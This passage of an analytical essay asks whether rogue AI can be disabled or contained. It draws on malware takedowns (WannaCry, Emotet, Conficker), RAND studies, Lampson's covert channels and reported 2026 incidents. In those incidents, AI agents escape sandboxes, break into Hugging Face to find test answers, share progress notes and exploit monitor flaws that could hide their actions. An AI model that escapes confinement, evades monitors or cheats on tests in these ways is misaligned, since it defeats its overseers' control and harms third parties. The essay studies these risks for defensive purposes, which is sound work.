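On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began to encrypt people's files and demand $300 in bitcoin to release them. It was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself. It got in through a flaw in Windows, using an exploit that hackers had stolen, allegedly from the US National Security Agency, and leaked. Mackenzie reports in *WannaCry Aftershock* that it hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but the victims hadn't installed it.

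Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, got hold of a copy that afternoon and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody had registered. He registered it, as he had done with several thousand such addresses over the previous year. Infected computers would then contact his server, and he could count them.

He didn't know that he had just stopped the worm. Each time WannaCry started on a new computer, it tried to reach this address, and it attacked only if it got no answer. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, recalls an employee telling him that registering the address had set off the encryption. He checked by running the worm twice. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the connection.

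Hutchins thinks WannaCry's creators were trying to keep analysts from studying the worm, though they may have wanted an off switch. Some sandboxes answer every request to a web address, even one that doesn't exist. An answer from an unregistered address would therefore suggest that the worm was in a sandbox, so it was written to quit when it got one. Once Hutchins had registered the address, every new copy got an answer and quit.

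This case supports the argument about as well as any could. All the copies shared an accidental flaw, and one person used it to stop new attacks worldwide on the day the outbreak began. He didn't have to find the infected computers, because each copy contacted him. But he found the flaw by luck, and using it didn't help people who had already lost their files. He also warned that someone could remove the flawed check and start the attacks again.

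A version without the check appeared two days later. In the last three months of 2018, the security company Sophos, where Mackenzie worked, blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers and found 12,481 different versions of the worm among them. It saw the original only 40 times. All 2,725 versions that Mackenzie's team could examine bypassed the check. Whoever made them had edited the finished program without having its source code, in some cases changing only the last two letters of the web address.

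The part that encrypts files happened to be damaged in all 2,725 versions, so they spread without locking anyone's data. The original was also still on some computers, so somebody has to keep the registered address online. In June 2019 alone, that address prevented about 60 million attacks.

### A bug in Emotet, and a police update

Defenders deliberately exploited a flaw in Emotet, a malicious program that spread through email attachments. Criminals rented access to the computers it infected and installed other malicious software on them. In early February 2020, its developers changed how it installed itself. In *EmoCrash*, Quinn (2020) explains how he found a flaw in the new method within about two days.

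Emotet now looked up a file name in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Quinn wrote a script that first put 832 bytes of data there, which was more than Emotet had made room for, so Emotet crashed before it could install itself. The script could protect a clean computer or disable Emotet on an infected one.

Quinn's employer, Binary Defense, gave the script to other security teams and asked them not to publish it, because Emotet's developers would have fixed the flaw. An update in April changed the installation method again, but Emotet still checked the old registry entry, so the script still made it crash after it installed itself and before it could contact its operators. The script stopped working on 6 August, when another update removed the faulty code. The developers may never have known about the script, since they had stopped using the old installation method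 in April.

The EmoCrash script worked for 182 days, but it faced a full Emotet spam campaign for only about 20 of them, because Emotet sent no spam from about 7 February to 17 July. It also worked only on computers whose administrators had run it. It is therefore a poor model for stopping a rogue AI that has already taken over a machine, because anyone who can run a script on the machine can usually also turn the machine off.

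In January 2021 police tried a different method against the Emotet malware. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers in the preceding nine months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. These computers regularly downloaded updates from the servers. The police replaced the next update with their own file, which cut the computers off from the criminals. On 25 April they also uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines.

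The police used Emotet's own update system to shut it down, rather than exploiting a bug in the program. This method reached far more computers than EmoCrash had.

Emotet came back in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the operators of TrickBot, another network of infected computers, were installing it on machines they already controlled. By March 2022 it had infected about 130,000 computers in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022). That was about 8% of the earlier figure, though the newer count covered a shorter period. Emotet's operators had also changed how it encrypted its messages.

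The takedown therefore gave people almost ten months without Emotet and left it much smaller afterwards. That would count as disabling it if the aim was to prevent an attack planned for that spring, but not if the aim was to get rid of Emotet for good, because some of the people behind it were still free and had the program. Anyone who kept a copy of a rogue AI's weights could restart it in the same way.

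Police still use this approach. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports that on 12 November 2026 they announced the seizure of 235 servers behind three other families of criminal software.

### Conficker, six years later

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long copies can survive after their operators have lost control of them. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but in January a third of computers still lacked the fix. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security websites.

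*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) explains how the Conficker worm received instructions. Every day, the infected computers generated 250 new web addresses and tried to contact them. The operators had to register only one address to send new instructions, while the defenders had to block all 250. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to do this, and they mostly succeeded.

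In March 2009, however, they made two small mistakes, which let the operators update some of the infected computers. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day, and its copies could pass updates directly to each other. In April the operators used it to sell a fake antivirus program, which nearly a million people bought.

The operators eventually abandoned the network, and in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fake program. But almost a million computers still had the worm in 2014. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million copies would take about 30 years to fall below one. CyberScoop (2017) reports that the security company Trend Micro counted 2.6 million infections in 2017, but Trend Micro used a different method, so the higher count doesn't mean that Conficker had grown.

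Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Internet providers may have thought a worm that no longer did much wasn't worth contacting customers about. People would surely try harder to remove a dangerous AI. But the defenders against this worm had six years, a fix from Microsoft and daily records of the infected addresses, and they still failed to remove every copy.

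Many copies of Conficker survived, but they did little harm without orders, so defenders only had to cut them off from their operators. That wouldn't be enough to make copies of a capable AI harmless, because they could plan for themselves.

WannaCry and EmoCrash support the claim that people can stop hostile software through accidental flaws, even without its source code. But somebody removed the flaw after two days in WannaCry's case and after six months in EmoCrash's. Emotet's return and Conficker's survival suggest that stopping a program once doesn't mean it can be disabled everywhere.

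### The race between copying and removal

To stop a program that keeps copying itself, defenders have to remove copies faster than it makes them. A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the difference between these two rates. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real AI.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours, and after each doubling defenders remove a fraction *f* of them. Each round multiplies the number of copies by 2(1 − *f*), so the number falls only if *f* is more than one half. If defenders remove 40% of the copies each round, the number still grows by 20% every six hours.

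If they remove 90%, each round leaves a fifth as many copies as before. Starting from 10,000, the expected number falls to 2,000, 400, 80, 16, 3.2 and then 0.64 after six rounds, or 36 hours. Some copies could still be left at that point. If each copy has an independent 90% chance of removal in each round, the chance that none is left after 36 hours is only about 55%. After another 12 hours it is about 98%.

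Stopping too early would be a serious mistake, because a single missed copy, left alone, would grow back to 10,000 in about 80 hours, or a little more than 13 doublings.

Some copies would also be harder to find than others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are on machines that the defenders can't see, and all their descendants stay hidden. The defenders would remove nearly all the visible copies in about a day and a half, but the hidden ones would grow to 10,000 within 40 hours. Removing 99% of the visible copies instead of 90% wouldn't affect the hidden ones.

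### Why an AI isn't quite like a worm

A worm like WannaCry is a few megabytes and takes a fraction of a second to send over a fast connection. A large AI model's weights are far bigger. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, at 1.1 terabytes, would take almost two and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, and about a day at a tenth of that speed. An AI that size would copy itself more slowly than a worm, and a network's owner would be more likely to notice the transfer.

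The AI would also need suitable machines to run on. Conficker could use almost any unpatched Windows computer, but a model like Ergo needs a powerful server with expensive chips. There are far fewer of these, and their owners have good reason to monitor them. The AI would run out of machines much sooner than a worm would, and defenders would have fewer places to search.

Neither limit is absolute. A smaller model could run on more machines, though it would probably be less capable. An AI could also store its weights on ordinary hard drives until another copy loaded them onto a server. And it might start from several places at once, since models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out.

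The AI's ability to adapt would make it much harder to stop. WannaCry couldn't remove its own flaw, and people had to write each of Emotet's updates. A capable AI could notice that some of its copies were failing, work out why, and change the rest. Defenders might get only one chance to use a flaw, and would have to use it on as many copies as possible at once. The police would also have no operators to arrest.

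A flaw like the one Hutchins found might let the AI's creators reach every copy. For example, if all the copies regularly read the same website, the creators could post text there that would stop any copy that read it. This would work only if the copies kept reading that website and none of them warned the others in time.

### Three last resorts

In November 2025 RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of what a government could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. It considers three options: setting off nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet, and using other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through.

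Vermeer chose options that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice, so he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and that people would therefore accept a great deal of damage to stop it.

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. Near its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it.

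One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. A larger warhead wouldn't help much, because the strength levels off. Vermeer calculates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how much.

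Even then, many computers might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much damage the pulses would do is to set one off.

The plan would make sense only if the pulses destroyed enough of the equipment the AI depended on, and if the United States had enough suitable warheads and rockets. The damage would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. That is doubtful, since people would lose much of their electricity and communications, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe they weren't under attack. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would be met, particularly if the pulses had to cover the world.

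**Shutting down the internet**

The internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks, which exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their lists at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. To arrange this, the US government would have to control nearly all of the largest networks, and many of them are in other countries.

An easier step might be to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers store the results of earlier lookups, so most names would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

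Governments could also physically disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some of the rest.

These measures wouldn't remove the AI from the machines it was already on, but they could help a great deal by slowing the copying. If the number of copies doubled every 60 hours instead of every six, defenders could keep up by removing only half of them every 60 hours. But people would have to organise the removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies were struggling to work without it. The AI's creators also couldn't send an exploit to a distant machine they had no connection to.

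Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could spread to the machines a rogue AI was using. "Digital vermin" would use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Damaged versions of the WannaCry worm accidentally act somewhat like digital vermin. The original worm skips any computer that already has a version of WannaCry, so the damaged versions protect the computers they are on. But a rogue AI could try to delete the vermin and take back the machine. Vermeer suggests giving the vermin an off switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

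A hunter/killer AI would need enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that this may not be possible, because restrictions that kept it safe could make it too weak to win. It would have an advantage in computing power, since people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

Of the three options, only this one requires the rogue AI's machines to be exploitable. Both kinds of program would have to break into those machines, and Vermeer notes that digital vermin would fail if the AI had already secured them. An AI that fixed each machine's vulnerabilities as soon as it arrived there would therefore be much harder to hunt. Traps such as Mantis don't have to break in, but they work only on copies that come to them.

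Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, though he thinks AI tools have a somewhat better chance than the other two. He suggests that governments could combine all three, keeping nuclear weapons as the last resort. He also wants governments to agree on plans with each other before a crisis, and thinks the lack of good options makes it more important to prevent one.

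He calls the study preliminary, and its section on AI tools is the most likely to become outdated. AI has become much better at finding flaws since he wrote it. That makes a hunter/killer AI more realistic, but it also makes a rogue AI more likely to find and repair the same flaws first.

### Who is attacking?

Governments would have to know they were dealing with a rogue AI before they could use any of these options. RAND tested this in a crisis exercise that it ran four times from spring 2025, with groups that included current and former US officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

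The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the participants learned that AI agents were acting on their own. By then the agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

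The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading. It would be very hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its cooperation.

An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like another country's work, although the scenario didn't include that. Even without that deception, a week's delay could be disastrous. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become about 268 million (2²⁸) in a week, though in practice the AI would run out of suitable machines long before then.

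Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far. Four runs of an invented scenario can't show whether they were right, but in those runs even experienced officials lacked a plan. The participants didn't know which systems they could shut down separately or which infrastructure to disconnect first.

They did identify some measures that would make sense whoever was attacking. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and drones. A government could begin all of these on the first day, while investigators were still working out who was responsible.

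## Does the same argument show that an advanced AI cannot be contained?

Governments would need none of these measures if the AI had stayed on its intended machines, but the sandbox, network barrier and monitor that keep it there are complex systems too. If every complex system has exploitable flaws, the AI might use theirs to get out. This argument has the same form and the same gap as the one for shutting an AI down. Even if a flaw exists, the AI has to find it, reach it, and get out before anyone notices and stops it. Someone who thinks an AI's creators might fail to find a usable flaw in time needs a reason to expect the AI to do better.

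Both conclusions can be true. An AI could escape through one flaw, and its creators could then disable it through another. But anyone who finds the premise reassuring also has to accept that it implies the sandbox can be hacked.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could safely use a stranger's program. Suppose a company gives its salary records to a program that calculates taxes. The program needs the records, but it might secretly pass them to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

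The program could leak the records in obvious ways, such as saving them in a file that its owner opens later or sending the owner a message. An operating system can forbid both.

Other leaks are harder to block. The owner has to see the bill, for instance, so the program could hide information in the amount. If the bill can be anything from $10.00 to $20.23, there are 1,024 possible amounts, enough to identify which of 1,024 employees earns the most.

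Many systems also prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A program with read-only access to a file can open it to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. The owner's program detects the signal by trying to open the same file for writing.

Even without a shared file, the program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program running there can detect the pattern by measuring its own slowdown. Other activity on the machine will add noise to the signal, but Lampson points out that a suitable encoding can get the message through however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero.

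Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody intended it to carry information. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of the trusted computing base working properly. Fixing every bug therefore wouldn't remove them, and even a verified kernel such as seL4 can have one.

The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call on any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. He argued that engineers could instead list all the channels and block each one, but he doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Unknown channels may remain after an engineer has blocked every known one, just as unknown bugs may remain after a developer has fixed every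 known one.

Lampson also suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much information a channel can carry. This protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 100 bits per second, a 16-character password would leak in just over a second, while a model the size of Ergo would take about 2,800 years. A slow covert channel is therefore almost useless to an AI trying to copy its weights to another machine, but it could be enough to coordinate with another AI.

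### Can a program tell whether another program will do harm?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a perfect guard that receives a program and its input, runs the program if it is harmless, and blocks it otherwise. The guard relies on a checker called Harm, which always correctly determines whether running the program would harm people.

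Their proof that Harm can't exist works like the password-file example used earlier for Rice's theorem. For any program T, they construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs T and then harms people. T is isolated from the world and can't hurt anyone itself, so HaltHarm does harm only if T finishes. A correct answer from Harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. No algorithm can determine that for every program, so neither Harm nor the perfect guard can exist.

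The proof is correct, but the paper's title claims more than the proof shows. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking every harmful program while allowing every harmless one. Engineers can settle for a guard that refuses to run any program it can't check, even if some of those programs are harmless, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a guard.

Containment in the ordinary sense also doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A locked cell holds a prisoner whether or not the guards know what he would do outside. The proof relies on this when it counts T as harmless because T is isolated.

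People can solve particular cases of a problem that no algorithm solves in general, as with the ambiguous grammars mentioned earlier. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as a program of their size can before stopping. No algorithm can identify them at every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians believed that about 40 programs of one small size would run forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 a group of volunteers settled the question for that size with a computer-checked proof. But the next size up is far harder, and an advanced AI is enormously larger than programs of either size.

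Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that engineers often accept approximate answers to such problems, which at best would leave a small chance of error. People also run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are right to feel confident about nearly all of them. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. They also think it couldn't be limited to programs simple enough to check, because people would want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

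That objection is strongest when the danger lies in the AI's advice. If an AI designs a drug, a sandbox can keep the AI off the internet, but it can't show whether the drug is safe. People would have to test the drug or decline to use it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) also points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. It still concludes that boxing a powerful AI is unlikely to work, and quotes an earlier publication, according to which researchers seemed to generally agree that nobody could keep an AI confined. By 2026, there was some evidence to test this practical prediction against.

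### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI tested several models' hacking ability in an environment it described as "highly isolated" (OpenAI, 2026). The models still found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

They had internet access from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruder, stopped it and announced the break-in, though it did not know where the intruder came from.

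People had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent use the internet without permission. A month later, staff who investigated another alert advised that the test didn't need to stop.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get free in order to cheat on a very hard test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI later found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to attack the infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. How often a barrier fails evidently depends on both the barrier and how hard the AI tries to get past it.

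By September OpenAI had replaced live internet access in its most advanced training with an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September a model found a way out through a configuration error, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post, and that it used its limited access to question a public chatbot.

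Anthropic and Meta have also reported sandbox escapes in their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create false identities online. But the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as OpenAI notes, so these cases are better evidence of how models behave than of whether barriers can contain them. In another case, models at a testing company had no barrier to overcome because someone had misconfigured a supposedly isolated environment.

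The strongest evidence for the premise comes from OpenAI's test of its own defences. After July it cut most of the connections between its models' environment and the outside, but kept some for measurements, logs and identity checks. It then had AI agents attack the services behind these connections. The agents found flaws that gave limited internet access "in almost every one of these services", according to the company's statement in Business Standard.

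The agents also found ways to escape from virtual machines, which imitate separate computers on shared hardware, and to exchange messages through side effects of that hardware. Lampson had warned of such channels 53 years earlier. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired what it could and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that statement does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

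The monitors had flaws too. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several in a trial review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't yet verified this in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

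OpenAI still trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But the training system keeps some outside connections, Diario TI reports, because people need them to run and monitor the experiments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that complete disconnection would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would be worth the cost. Lampson's description, "quite impractical", still applies, although a company could decide to pay for complete disconnection if a model were dangerous enough.

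### How much do several layers help?

If each barrier has flaws, an obvious response is to use several. Suppose an AI has to get through three barriers, and each one fails once in 100 tries, independently of the others. All three fail together once in a million tries (0.01³). But a thousand agents trying a hundred times each would make 100,000 tries, and the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

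An escape is much more likely if the layers share a flaw. All three might run on the same operating system, for example, or accept the same administrator's password. If a shared flaw lets one try in 1,000 through all three layers, the chance of an escape within 5,000 tries is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and adding a fourth layer with the same flaw wouldn't lower it.

The one-in-a-million figure also applies only if the AI has to start again after each failure. If it can get through one layer, stay there, and work on the next, it needs only about 300 tries on average, 100 for each layer. In July the agents left each other notes about what they had found, so one agent's progress became the starting point for others.

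OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes that address both problems. The company removed potentially vulnerable services that many experiments shared, and redesigned its network so that breaking into one part doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

Detecting failed attempts also greatly reduces the AI's chance of escaping. Suppose people detect 1% of them and permanently stop the AI the first time they do. Even with the shared flaw, its chance of escaping before they catch it falls from near certainty to about 9%. If there are three independent layers and the AI can't keep its progress between attempts, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. These figures assume that people act on the alert, which they failed to do in June.

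### Why containing an AI differs from disabling it

People are the attackers when they try to hack an AI to shut it down, but when they try to contain it, they are the defenders and the AI is the attacker. If every complex system is hackable, both attackers have flaws to look for, so any advantage must come from something else.

A developer has a large advantage while an AI runs on the developer's own machines, because it decides what connections exist and can stop the AI without having to exploit a flaw. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, locked away its weights, and began rebuilding the machines its agents had taken over. A developer can also design its controls so that a fault restricts the AI. OpenAI, for example, made its models stop if the central halt system breaks down. The developer loses these advantages once the AI is running on somebody else's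 computers.

The owner also has more information than the model. A developer can record everything a model writes, inspect its internal activity, and review the record later. The model has only the information available in its environment, and may be unable to distinguish a real weakness from a trap. In September OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

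OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring. The alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but it suggests that people could have stopped the agents in time. An AI that knew how the monitoring worked might be harder to catch, and an escaped AI could read news about the search for it.

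The AI has an advantage because it can try to escape thousands of times, while its creators may get very few chances to disable it once it escapes.

Developers can reduce this advantage by attacking their own barriers first. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models do this continuously, and uses the results in deciding whether training can proceed safely. The models can try as often as the company's computing budget allows, and a successful escape in a test harms nobody if the test is well isolated. But the model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its barrier.

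The developer's other advantage is that a barrier can be much simpler than the AI behind it. The premise applies to complex systems, and the developer chooses how complex the barrier is. Developers can try to shrink the trusted computing base until they can check all of it, whereas shutting down an AI through an accidental flaw depends on its software containing a suitable one. A computer with no network hardware doesn't need a program to block its internet connection. A link with only a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the AI's side can bring data in without carrying any out.

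OpenAI's training environment is much more complex, combining restricted containers, virtual machines, identity checks and traffic filters, all of which can have flaws. The company needs them because its researchers want to run many experiments at once and monitor them remotely. A small verified kernel would make some of this safer, but it wouldn't close the covert channels between programs that share a processor. Giving each AI its own machine would close many of those channels but cost much more.

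### The cost of a perfect box

An AI that nobody can communicate with is useless. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who said that a simulated world that leaks no information "is impossible, or at least pointless". Letting people read an AI's answers gives it a legitimate channel through which it could persuade them to release it. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to restrict the AI to answering yes or no. Twenty answers would carry only 20 bits, too few for a computer program or a persuasive speech, but they could still mislead someone who asked whether it was safe to release the AI.

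A developer can accept strict limits for a few months of training, but customers buy agents to do things in the outside world. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives the example of OpenAI's Dots, agents that browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. Once a model does this kind of work, isolation can't be its main safeguard. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's training to behave well and on controls over what it may do. If those fail after release, copies of the model will already have the internet access the sandbox was meant to block.
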